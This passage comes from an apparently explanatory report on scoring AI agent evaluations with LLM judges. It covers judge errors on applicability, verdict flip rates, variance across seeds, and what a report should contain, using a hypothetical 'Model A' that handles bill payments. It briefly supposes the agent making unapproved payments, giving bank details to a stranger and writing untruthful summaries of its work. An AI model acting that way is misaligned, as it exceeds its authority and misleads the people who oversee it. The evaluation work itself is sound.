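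Wu and colleagues separately audited individual checks, using another program and a language model that could not see the original verdicts. Where those two agreed, they used that answer as the reference. By that standard, 4.4% of the code's passes and 19.0% of its fails were wrong. The published figures imply 12 wrong passes and 12 wrong fails among 338 checks, which would cancel out and leave the sample's overall pass rate correct. Five of the wrong fails involved a screenshot requirement that nobody had set up for the task, so there was nothing to check.

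Neither comparison used human labels, and a program and a language model could make the same errors. Still, the audit found where the code's mistakes were concentrated, which a single agreement figure for whole runs could not show. Model A's evaluators can improve on this with little effort by having a person read all 60 runs that the code decided.

### When the judge gets applicability wrong

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a judge tells passes from fails, but a judge that also decides whether a check applies can make other mistakes. It can mark a failure as N/A because the record shows no request for approval, or mark a run as a pass when there was no bill to pay.

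Suppose Model A's evaluators hand all 200 runs to such a judge, and that careful human readers would find 80 passes, 30 fails and 90 N/A runs. The true pass rate is 80/110, or 72.7%. The judge sorts the runs like this:

| Truth | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Judge: N/A | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass | 76 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| Fail | 3 | 18 | 9 | 30 |
| N/A | 9 | 0 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 88 | 22 | 90 | 200 |

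The judge marks exactly 110 runs as applicable, so its applicability rate looks perfect. But it has replaced 9 failures in the denominator with 9 not-applicable runs, which raises the pass rate to 88/110, or 80.0%.

The ordinary correction moves the pass rate even further from the truth. If people check only the runs that the judge called a pass or a fail, and set aside any they consider N/A, they will find a sensitivity of 76/80 and a specificity of 18/21. The formula then gives 81.4%. It leaves out the 9 failures that the judge marked N/A, because nobody checked those runs.

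In an appendix, Lee and colleagues extend the correction to any number of categories. The evaluators estimate how often each true category receives each of the judge's labels, which here means how often a true fail becomes a pass, a fail or N/A, and the same for true passes and true N/A runs. They then solve three equations for the three true counts. The equation for the judge's passes is:

88 = 0.95 × passes + 0.10 × fails + 0.10 × N/A runs

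With the corresponding equations for the judge's 22 fails and 90 N/A runs, the solution is 80, 30 and 90.

The recovery is exact only because the example assumes the evaluators know the error rates exactly. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge sorting 1,000 items into six categories, with 200 labelled items to estimate its errors. In one category that actually had 250 items, the correction lowered the estimate from 312 to 265. In another that had 300, it changed the estimate from 322 to 280, which was hardly any closer. More categories require more labels, and rare categories may contain too few examples to estimate anything.

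Model A's evaluators can avoid the problem by using the accounts to determine which runs are applicable. Where no such record exists, the sample that humans review has to include runs that the judge marked N/A.

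## How much do a judge's verdicts change when it is run again?

If the evaluators sent Model A's 50 judged records to the same judge again, some verdicts would probably change. This problem is separate from leniency or strictness, because a judge that is too lenient or too strict can make the same mistake every time. How much these changes matter depends on whether the evaluators need the overall pass rate or the verdict on a particular run.

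### What "across seeds" can mean

A report might give Model A's result as "70.9% ± 1.4 across three seeds". "Seed" often just means one repetition, so the ± is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the evaluators repeated.

| What the evaluators repeat | What stays the same | What the differences reflect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's attempts | Scenarios, judge and judge's prompt | Changes in the model's behavior, plus the judge's instability |
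| The judge's reading of saved records | Records, judge and prompt | The judge's instability alone |
| The reading, with a reworded prompt | Records and judge | Sensitivity to wording, plus the judge's instability |
| The reading, by another judge | Records and prompt | Disagreement between judges, plus their instability |

None of these accounts for variation from the choice of scenarios. Even if all three seeds gave nearly the same pass rate, a new set of scenarios could give a very different one.

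### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same verdict

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, calculating the probability of every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. A fixed seed makes any random draws repeatable. The reply should therefore be the same every time if the calculated probabilities are also the same.

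A judge run on a hosted model may give different verdicts on the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. Some models also send each token through only part of their network, and other customers' requests may influence which part. The provider may also run the same model on different hardware.

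These differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks highest when two are almost equally probable. If the judge reasons before giving its verdict, one changed token can lead to a different verdict.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) lists these mechanisms as likely causes but could not test them from outside the provider's systems. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) cites an earlier study by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty that found no variation in open-weight judges run locally at temperature zero, which suggests that hosting is at least partly responsible. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's judgments varied despite temperature zero and a fixed seed, and notes that OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical output under those settings. Some models don't let users set the temperature. For this reason, Claude Opus 4.7 ran at the provider's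 default in *JudgeSense*, while the other 24 judges ran at zero.

### The flip rate

The flip rate is how often two judgments of the same unchanged record disagree. If the judge passes a record with probability p, the two judgments can be a pass followed by a fail or a fail followed by a pass, and each has probability p(1 − p). So:

flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

The chance that two runs give different verdicts is 0% for a record that the judge always passes, 18% for one it passes 90% of the time, and 50% for one it passes half the time. With more than two possible outcomes, the chance is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of each outcome. For three outcomes, it can be as high as 67%.

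To estimate the flip rate, the evaluators run the judge on each record several times and calculate the share of verdict pairs that disagree. Ten verdicts make 45 pairs. If seven are passes and three are fails, 7 × 3 = 21 pairs disagree, or 46.7%. The judge's overall flip rate is the average over all records.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses the same name for a different quantity, the share of judgments that differ from the most common one. That share would be 30% for the same ten judgments. In the study, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, at a temperature of 1. The average rate was 13.6%.

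Yagubyan takes this to mean that about one verdict in seven would change if the judge ran again. But two single judgments disagree with each other more often than one judgment disagrees with the majority, so the rate at which two runs disagree must be between about 14% and 24%. The test was also hard, because the answers were deliberately close in quality. Their order varied between repeats too, so some flips may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

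At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The instability also varied widely between questions. At temperature 1, each judge had a rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 questions, but GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 questions and GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on 10.

### Four judges and ten repeats

In the most thorough study, Ayyagari tested four judges on Google Cloud's platform at temperature zero. The judges assessed saved answers from ten models on three benchmarks, and each judge repeated every judgment ten times. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge decides whether a model's answer is better than, worse than or tied with a fixed reference answer. On MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and a flip is a change in which of two models scores higher on a question, including a change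 to or from a tie.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

The flip rates for direct comparisons range from 0.13% to 9.7%. Part of this range could be an artifact, because Ayyagari did nothing to stop the platform from returning stored replies to repeated requests. Stored replies would make a judge look more consistent than it is, and the platform may have used them more for some judges than for others. Gemini, the main judge, also ran with the smallest reasoning budget it accepts, which could have made it more or less consistent.

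Gemini's verdict changed between runs on only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. Within that group, two judgments of the same comparison disagreed 39.6% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives the overall disagreement rate of 4.9%.

The other judges had similar flip rates, from 34% to 40%, on the comparisons where their verdicts varied. These rates depend partly on how the researcher selects the cases, so they do not by themselves show that judges are close to guessing on hard cases. The group includes only comparisons whose ten verdicts were not unanimous. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common, the average flip rate in the group would be 40.7%. With five verdicts per comparison instead of ten, it would be 50%.

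Judges differ mainly in how many comparisons get different verdicts when they are run again, and the number observed also depends on how many runs there are. If a judge is equally likely to pass or fail a record, five runs will produce mixed verdicts 94% of the time. If it passes the record 90% of the time, five runs will produce mixed verdicts only 41% of the time. Two judges' figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

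Each judge kept the same model in first place in every repeat, and no model switched between beating the reference and losing to it. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and top five models also stayed the same in all ten repeats. But in four of them, Gemini reversed the order of Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent as a judge, and more than half of the pairs of its repeats on Arena-Hard had different sets of models in the top three.

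Ayyagari then used a bootstrap to test which neighbors in the rankings clearly differed in quality. With Gemini as the judge, the test could not separate six of the nine neighboring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of the nine on AlpacaEval 2. Across all the judges, the number of pairs it could not separate ranged from two to seven.

The judges' instability explains very little of this. When Ayyagari removed it and resampled only the prompts, the count stayed the same in six of the seven combinations of judge and benchmark and fell by one in the seventh. Even a perfectly repeatable judge would leave most of these ranks unresolved, so resolving them requires more prompts.

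### Why the pass rate moves less than the verdicts

Yorke's study shows even more clearly that total scores can stay stable while individual verdicts change. GPT-4.1 judged saved answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, comparing those from GPT-4.1 mini with those from o3-mini. Three runs with identical settings gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Yet between any two runs, the verdict (win, loss or tie) changed on an average of 21.2% of the prompts.

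The score barely moved because most of the changes canceled out. Between the first two runs, the verdict changed on 105 prompts, moving towards GPT-4.1 mini on 56 and towards o3-mini on 49. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

This flip rate is well above those in Ayyagari's study. Yorke suggests several possible reasons. The two models were chosen because they were closely matched, each outcome combined two judgments (one for each order of the answers), and the prompt had the judge write out its reasoning. Prompts that asked only for a verdict gave much steadier results.

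Even a one-point change can alter a model's rank when scores are close. GPT-4.1 mini would have ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in the three runs.

Suppose that 10 of Model A's 42 judged verdicts are coin flips and the other 32 never change. Two runs of the judge will differ on an average of 10 × 0.5 = 5 records. The number of passes among the ten has a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.6, so the pass rate over the 110 applicable runs has a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points.

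The uncertainty from the limited number of runs is much larger. Treating the 110 runs as independent gives a standard error of √(0.709 × 0.291 / 110), or 4.3 points. This already includes the effect of the coin flips, because it is calculated from the final verdicts. A perfectly repeatable judge would reduce it only to about 4.1 points.

The manager who wants an overall pass rate can therefore mostly ignore this instability, but someone who wants to know whether Model A asked for approval in a particular run can't, because for ten of the runs the verdict is no better than a guess.

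A very inconsistent judge can still produce a steady total. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges keep the same preference when two answers swap places. Over ten repeats, the average inconsistency score of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points. But in a sample of 1,120 pairs, the model did not keep its preference 44.4% of the time.

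### Rewording the prompt or changing the judge

A judge changes some of its verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so not every change after a rewording is due to the new wording. *JudgeSense* separates the two by having each judge read an item four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. One pair of wordings is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The effect of rewording is how much lower agreement is between the two wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

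| Task | Average change in agreement |
|---|---:|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | −5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 points |

Only the first two effects clearly exceed 2 points, the researchers' threshold for the smallest change that matters in practice. They set this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. Much of the effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, since merging the ratings into "high" and "low" removes about 59% of it. A yes-or-no check like Model A's is probably less sensitive to wording than a rating.

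A judge whose verdicts vary between identical runs can seem unaffected by rewording. On coherence, Llama 3 8B gave the same verdict on every item when the prompt stayed the same and on 66.8% of items after rewording. For one setup of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 63.0% and 62.8%. DeepSeek's difference is close to zero, but its verdicts were no more dependable than Llama's. *JudgeSense* therefore excludes a judge from a task's average if its verdicts agree less than 90% of the time on that task.

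The formula behind the comparison shows why. For a pass-or-fail check, if rewording changes the probability of a pass from p to q, it adds this much disagreement to plain repetition:

(p − q)²

If the judge changes from always passing a record to always failing it, the extra disagreement is 100 percentage points. If its probability of passing the record falls from 60% to 40%, the extra disagreement is only 4 points, but the same change on every record would lower the pass rate by 20 points. Evaluators who test a new wording should therefore compare pass rates as well as flip rates.

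Yorke measured changes to the Arena-Hard prompt in a similar way, by subtracting the average flip rate of the old and new prompts:

| Change to the judge's instructions | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over plain repetition | Change in score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Say that the task is coding help | 23.3% | 3.8 points | +0.5 |
| Put accuracy first | 26.9% | 6.7 points | −0.5 |
| Ask only for a verdict, without reasoning | 41.6% | 28.2 points | −4.1 |

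The verdict-only prompt was far more repeatable, with 5.6% of outcomes changing between its two runs. It also left out several other instructions, and the judge returned a tie on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. The study had almost no reference answers to check the verdicts against, so we can't tell which prompt gave better ones. Choosing a prompt for its low flip rate could mean choosing a judge that returns a tie whenever a case is difficult.

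Scores usually change more when the judge is replaced than when the same judge is run again. Dalerci and colleagues built a benchmark for German public administration and ran its main judge, GPT-4o mini, ten times on 200 outputs per task. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small but similar to the gap between models ranked next to each other. When they compared three judges, the scores for a single output varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeats of one judge.

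Much of this disagreement was systematic. Mistral Large 3 gave answers an average score of 0.898 for faithfulness to their source, while GPT-4o mini gave 0.823, partly because GPT-4o mini required the source to state a causal link explicitly. Repeated runs with GPT-4o mini alone would not reveal this difference.

Ayyagari found something similar with 15 expected rankings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten repeats with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every repeat with every judge. Even after 50 votes each, the two judges in Yagubyan's study preferred the same answer on only 22 of 29 questions.

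The software around a judge can also affect its consistency. *JudgeSense* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself on 99.8% of coherence ratings when called directly. Agreement fell to 68.4% when the model was run through agent software that sent 50 items at a time and gave no control over temperature. Evaluators should measure the flip rate in the setup they use for scoring.

### How much three seeds can tell you

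A standard deviation calculated from three repeats is very uncertain. If the results vary in a roughly normal way, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate. If three judge runs gave Model A's evaluators a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the interval would run from 0.7 to 8.8 points. With ten repeats and the same standard deviation, it would run from 1.0 to 2.6.

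The evaluators can get a better estimate from individual records than from the three totals. For a record with two possible verdicts, the variance is p(1 − p), which is half its flip rate. If the judge's errors on different records are independent, these variances add. So if two judge runs differ on an average of 5 records, the number of passes has a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.6. This again gives 1.4 points, but uses 42 records instead of three pass rates.

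### Which repetition reduces which uncertainty

The pass rate varies with the choice of scenarios, the model's behavior in each run and the judge's reading of each record. If there are S scenarios, R runs of each and J judgments of each run, the variance of the average pass rate is:

scenario variance / S + run variance / (S × R) + judgment variance / (S × R × J)

Scenario variance measures how much the true pass rate differs between scenarios. Run variance measures how much the model's behavior changes between attempts at the same scenario. Judgment variance is half the average flip rate. More judgments reduce only the judgment term, more runs of each scenario reduce the run and judgment terms, and more scenarios reduce all three.

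The earlier arrangement for Model A has 22 scenarios with five applicable runs each, and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario. If ten verdicts are coin flips and the undecided runs count as fails, the three variances are about 0.103, 0.080 and 0.023.

| Design | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---:|
| 22 scenarios, 5 runs each, 1 judgment each | 7.5 points |
| The same, with 10 judgments each | 7.4 points |
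| The same, with 10 runs of each scenario | 7.2 points |
| 44 scenarios, 5 runs each, 1 judgment each | 5.3 points |

Judging every record ten times would barely help, and doubling the number of runs per scenario would help only slightly more. Doubling the number of scenarios would help far more and takes the same total number of runs.

A developer who only wants to know how a model does on this fixed set of scenarios can leave scenario variance out of the formula. The other two terms then give a standard error of 3.1 points, so repeating the runs is worthwhile. The formula does not include the effect of changing the wording or the judge. Either change can move many verdicts in the same direction, and adding scenarios, runs or repeated judgments would not average this out.

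### When the judge switches between a verdict and N/A

So far, a flip has changed the number of passes but not the number of applicable runs. If the judge also decides whether the check applies, the denominator can change as well.

Suppose the evaluators let the judge decide this, and on 10 of Model A's 24 failures it chooses at random between "fail" and "N/A". Model A has 78 passes every time, but the denominator varies from 100 to 110. It averages 105, which gives a pass rate of about 74.3% instead of 70.9%. The standard deviation between repeats is only 1.1 points, so three seeds could give similar pass rates that are all too high, and averaging them would not fix the error. If the judge instead chose at random between "pass" and "N/A" on 10 of the passes, the pass rate would average 69.5%.

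On those ten records, the flip rate is 0% if it counts only pairs with two decided verdicts, because every decided verdict is a fail, and 50% if N/A counts as an outcome. Ayyagari treats ties the second way, counting a change from a win to a tie as a flip, just like a change from a win to a loss.

Evaluators can avoid this by first deciding which cases are N/A, as recommended earlier, and keeping those decisions fixed while they repeat the judgments. They can measure separately how stable the N/A decisions are.

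### Majority votes and abstentions

Evaluators often run an unstable judge several times and take a majority vote. This is straightforward when every vote is a pass or a fail, but otherwise the result can depend on how abstentions are counted. Suppose five readings of one record produce two passes, one fail and two answers of "can't decide". The record passes by two votes to one if the evaluators ignore the abstentions, but it is undecided if a verdict needs at least three of the five votes.

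The stricter rule is safer because ignoring abstentions would let one confident reading decide a record even when the other four were abstentions for lack of evidence. Unreadable replies fall under the normal retry rule instead.

N/A votes need a separate count. If the five readings are two passes, one fail and two N/As, the judge treated the check as applicable in three of the five, so the record should stay in the denominator. It is undecided because neither pass nor fail has three votes. Picking the most common answer would produce a tie between "pass" and "N/A".

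A judge may need to be run many times to give a stable verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single judgment matched the majority of 50 in 86.6% of cases. On average, three votes were enough to reach about 90%, and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough to reach 95%. When the verdicts on a record split about evenly, there is no real majority to find, so a person should read the record.

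Voting can also change the pass rate. If the judge has a 60% chance of passing each record, single judgments give an average pass rate of 60%, but taking the majority of 11 judgments gives 75%. Averaging all the judgments is therefore a better way to estimate how often the judge passes records than counting the majority verdicts. Voting makes more sense when somebody needs one label for each record.

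### Removing the unstable scenarios

Chen and colleagues object that a majority vote hides instability from anyone who later uses the results. For TurnFlow, their benchmark of long conversations, they removed unstable scenarios before calculating any pass rates. For each scenario, the judge read the records of four models 15 times each at temperature zero. If the verdict on any of the four changed even once, they dropped the scenario for every model. They then scored each remaining conversation with a single judgment.

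Excluding scenarios that the judge scores inconsistently makes the remaining verdicts more repeatable. But the pass rate then describes only the remaining scenarios, which may be easier or harder for the models than the excluded ones.

Removing Model A's ten coin-flip runs would raise its pass rate. If 5 of them passed in the original judgment, Model A would have 73 passes in the remaining 100 applicable runs, or 73.0% instead of 70.9%. The rate rises because the coin-flip runs pass less often than the others. For a model with a pass rate below 50%, removing such runs would lower the rate.

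The filter also can't guarantee that the remaining verdicts are stable. A record that the judge passes 95% of the time has a 46% chance of giving 15 identical verdicts. Nor can the filter detect a mistake that the judge makes all 15 times. Records from other models may be less stable than those from the four models used in the filter. In a separate check on 100 scenarios, which allowed one inconsistent verdict per model, 96 were stable with four models and 93 with ten. Chen and colleagues tried different language models for extracting the evidence, and these led to the same verdict in 92% to 96% of cases.

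If a filter removes 4% of the scenarios, the pass rate on the rest can differ from the rate on the full set by at most 4 percentage points. TurnFlow's rule was stricter than the one in the check, so it probably removed more scenarios. Evaluators can avoid this shift by keeping the unstable runs and scoring each one as the fraction of repeated judgments that pass it. Model A's ten coin-flip runs would then contribute about five passes, and its pass rate would stay at about 70.9%.

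## What should a report of such an evaluation contain?

An evaluation report should contain enough information for readers to recalculate the pass rate under a different counting rule and decide how far to trust it. For Model A, this information takes up about a page.

### A sample report for Model A

To fill in every line, suppose that Model A attempted each of 40 scenarios five times, and that in 22 of the scenarios a bill fell due in every run. In 60 of the 90 N/A runs, the supplier withdrew the invoice after Model A queried it. In the other 30, the scenario itself removed the bill. In 6 of the 8 undecided runs, the judge answered that it couldn't decide, and in the other 2 its reply was still unreadable after a retry.

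The report should open with the pass rate and its denominator in one sentence:

> Model A asked for approval before paying in 78 of the 110 runs in which a bill fell due (70.9%), with 8 undecided runs counted as failures.

Next comes a table with a row for each scoring stage:

| Stage | Runs received | Pass | Fail | Undecided: judge can't tell | Undecided: error | N/A | Passed on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
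| Accounts (was a bill due?) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 110 |
| Code | 110 | 48 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| LLM judge | 50 | 30 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 78 | 24 | 6 | 2 | 90 | |

The two undecided columns need different fixes because a person can settle a hard case, but an unreadable reply may only need a better output format. Evaluators who use Inspect can fill in the error column from its reason codes. According to UK AISI, three standard codes cover failures of the tested model (a wrong format, a refusal or an empty reply), one covers failures of the judge, and one covers other scoring failures. Evaluators should take these counts from the individual attempts, not from Inspect's averages.

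The remaining figures each need a sample size:

| Figure | Result | Based on |
|---|---:|---|
| Applicability rate | 55% | 110 of 200 runs |
| N/A because of Model A's own actions | 60 runs | 90 N/A runs |
| Decision coverage | 92.7% | 102 of 110 applicable runs |
| Worst-case bounds | 70.9% to 78.2% | 8 undecided runs |
| 95% interval, allowing for undecided runs | 55% to 89% | 22 scenarios, five runs each |
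| Judge's sensitivity | 95% (86% to 98%) | 57 of 60 true passes |
| Judge's specificity | 70% (55% to 82%) | 28 of 40 true fails |
| Bounds corrected for the judge's errors | 68.0% to 75.2% | The same 100 labelled runs |
| Judge's flip rate | 11.9% | 42 decided records, ten readings each |

A note should explain that the 55% to 89% interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of scenarios, randomness in the model's behavior and the missing verdicts, but not for the judge's leniency.

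An appendix can list the passes in each scenario. Model A's 32 applicable runs without a pass could come from six scenarios in which it never passes, plus two runs in other scenarios, or from one or two runs in every scenario. In the first case, the company could handle those six kinds of bill itself. That wouldn't work in the second case, because the runs without a pass are spread across every scenario.

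### The same results in one line

Here is a poor report of the same evaluation:

> Model A: 76.5% approval compliance (200 runs, 5 seeds, LLM judge).

Nothing in it is strictly false, but a reader can't recover:

- **How many runs tested the behavior.** The line suggests 153 passes out of 200, when there were 78 out of 102. Thirteen passes out of 17 would also give 76.5%.
- **What happened in the other 98 runs.** In 90 there was nothing to test, and in 8 the scoring gave no verdict.
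- **How uncertain the rate is.** A Wilson interval based on 200 independent runs would be 70% to 82%, about a third as wide as the one in the full report.
- **What the evaluators repeated.** "5 seeds" could mean five attempts by the model or five readings by the judge.
- **How much depends on the judge.** The judge decided 42 runs, code decided 60, and the line gives no error rate for either.
- **Whether Model A affected the denominator.** Its queries removed the bill in 60 runs.
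- **When the evaluators chose the counting rule.** They could have picked it after seeing the results.

### Three published checklists

Three of the papers on judges discussed earlier end with advice on reporting. They cover different ground:

| Subject | Rao and Callison-Burch | Fiedler | Ayyagari |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the number measures | The type of verdict, such as yes-or-no or graded | The estimand, and any correction for judge errors | Not covered |
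| Judge's accuracy | Counts of how human and judge verdicts match, or at least precision and recall | Sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals | Not covered |
| Missing verdicts | How often they occur and how the evaluators treat them | Not covered | Not covered |
| Repeated judgments | Not covered | Whether the intervals allow for them | At least five, with the share of items that ever change and the flip rate on those items |
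| Comparing models | Not covered | The difference in J, and whether the models share one set of labels | A paired test, with a tie if it can't separate them |
| Choice of judge | Separate counts for each judge on a panel | Not covered | Two judges from different families, or a claim limited to the one judge |
| Raw results | The counts above | Not covered | Every score from every repeat |

All three checklists require more than a bare score, and their recommendations are compatible. The main difference is that Rao and Callison-Burch's checklist and Fiedler's compare the judge with people, while Ayyagari's compares the judge with itself. A judge that made the same mistake every time would look perfect in Ayyagari's figures. The other two checklists wouldn't show which records a judge was guessing on, and a judge with good average accuracy could still be guessing on ten of Model A's.

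Fiedler also advises evaluators to weaken their claims when the judge does badly, and not to look for the correction that gives the most favorable result. Because the judge's specificity could be as low as 55%, Model A's evaluators shouldn't claim that the model meets a 70% requirement, even though the uncorrected bounds start at 70.9%.

Ayyagari's minimum of five readings is practical here, since 50 records need only 250 calls to the judge. Ayyagari acknowledges that it becomes a burden when judging is the main expense, for example when a developer is testing hundreds of prompts. Five readings also provide little information about any one record. By the Wilson formula, a record that passes all five times could still have a 43% chance of failing the next time, which is why Ayyagari calls five a floor. For Model A, the repeats mainly help identify records that a person should read.

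None of the checklists covers checks that are N/A because of the model's own behavior. Rao and Callison-Burch use "NA", but for an agreement statistic that can't be calculated because the humans or the judge gave every item the same label. Fiedler and Ayyagari recommend comparing models on matched items, which assumes that both models have a result for each item. If Model A gets an invoice withdrawn and Model B has to pay it, there is no pair to compare. The sample report's line about Model A's own actions is meant to fill this gap.

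### Official guidance

Official advice on reporting is recent and still general. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. In December 2026, NIST's list of releases still showed no final version.

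Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three reporting practices, which are quantifying uncertainty, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims. The draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual test items as well as totals, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers want the final version to also include the variation between runs of each task, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and an unauthorized purchase as equal failures. For Model A, this means giving the amount of each unapproved payment, since the pass rate alone would make twelve payments of $20 look worse than one of $200,000.

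Ten governments and regional bodies, including the US, the UK and the European Union, agreed on a further document in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) asks evaluators to:

- check the judge against human judgments on a representative sample;
- document the metric and how they combined repeated trials;
- report standard errors or intervals;
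- keep the logs of both the tested model and the judge, with the model version, provider, code version and settings.

Model A's evaluators should do all of this, but the document wasn't written for their kind of test. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do and leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. It also has no rule for N/A cases and doesn't cover how to interpret results.

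Transcripts can reveal problems that scores hide, but publishing them can make the test less usable. By reading transcripts, the Princeton researchers found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in a customer-service benchmark, which the final scores would not have shown. However, the International Network points out that keeping questions private reduces the risk that models train on them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the verdict on every run and a few full transcripts, and to let outside reviewers read the other transcripts in confidence.

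### What to decide before seeing the results

The four counting rules discussed earlier give Model A anything from 39.0% to 88.0%, so evaluators who choose a rule afterwards can choose their result. They should write down at least five decisions in advance:

| Decision | Model A's rule | What could go wrong if they decide later |
|---|---|---|
| When the check applies | The accounts show that a bill assigned to Model A was due and unpaid | They could drop runs in which it forgot the bill |
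| How to count | Passes over applicable runs, with undecided runs as failures | They could pick the highest of several rates |
| When to retry | One new judge call after an unreadable reply or lost connection, and none after "can't decide" | They could ask again only after a fail |
| How many runs | 40 scenarios, five runs each | They could stop when the rate looks good |
| Which reading counts | The first of ten | They could use the most favorable one, which would add about 2 points on average if ten verdicts are coin flips |

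The International Network's glossary calls preregistration best practice and describes it as approving the experiments and draft reports before work on the tested model begins. Evaluators can draft the report before they have results by writing the sample report above with the numbers left blank. If they can't say which runs belong in a cell, they have found an unclear rule while it is still easy to fix.

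They will need trial runs to develop the rules and the judge's prompt, and the scenarios used for this shouldn't count towards the published result. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of test items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, though it acknowledges that the absolute size of each set usually matters more than the percentages. With 40 scenarios, that split would leave 8 to 12 for the result, and a bill would fall due in only about four to seven of them. Model A's evaluators would do better to write a few extra scenarios for tuning and keep all 40 for the result.

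Evaluators sometimes have to change their plans. If they find that the accounts are missing from some runs, for example, they should correct the rule, explain why, and publish the pass rate under both versions of the rule.

### When a check applies to too few runs

Model A's perfect record on the bank-details check comes from only 9 applicable runs, so reporting "100% compliance" would be misleading. The report should give the count and the upper limit on the failure rate, "0 failures in 9 applicable runs; failure rate could be up to 28%", and the number of scenarios those runs came from. The rate column can contain "too few runs". When an agreement statistic can't be calculated, Rao and Callison-Burch similarly recommend publishing the counts and marking the statistic NA, instead of dropping the check or entering a zero.

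No single minimum number of scored scenarios suits every check, so evaluators should set one for each check in advance, based on the decision the pass rate will inform. If a check never applied, the report should list it as "not tested".

### Combining several checks into one score

Suppose there is a third check, on whether Model A describes its work truthfully in its final summary. It applies to all 200 runs, and Model A passes 160. The evaluators now have pass rates of 70.9%, 100% and 80.0% with denominators of 110, 9 and 200. There are three common ways to combine them:

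| Method | Calculation | Combined score |
|---|---|---:|
| Pool all the verdicts | (78 + 9 + 160) / (110 + 9 + 200) | 77.4% |
| Average the three rates | (70.9% + 100% + 80.0%) / 3 | 83.6% |
| Count runs that pass every applicable check | Requires the results of each run | 64% to 80% |

The last score is a range because the three rates don't show how many runs had both an untruthful summary and no pass on approval. If no run had both, 72 runs went wrong and 128 passed everything. If all 32 runs without a pass on approval also had an untruthful summary, only 40 went wrong.

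Averaging the rates gives each check equal weight, however few runs it applied to. One failure among the 9 bank-detail runs would lower the average by 3.7 points but the pooled score by only 0.3. Pooling has the opposite fault, because a check that rarely applies has little effect on the score, even if it covers the most serious harm. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the same problem in measuring judges' agreement with people, and recommend reporting all three versions when there are more than a handful of checks.

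Counting runs that pass every applicable check is the easiest of the three to interpret, but it favors models to which fewer checks apply. A model that passes each check 80% of the time, independently, would pass 80% of runs with one applicable check but only 51% of runs with three.

For a decision about payments, it is better to report each check separately. No number of truthful summaries makes up for giving a stranger the bank details, and any single score implies a rate at which one can offset the other. NIST was still exploring how to weight different indicators when it reported on ARIA, a pilot evaluation that integrates several types of data. If a single figure is unavoidable, evaluators should use the share of runs that pass every applicable check, fix the definition in advance and print the separate rates beside it.

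### The shortest acceptable form

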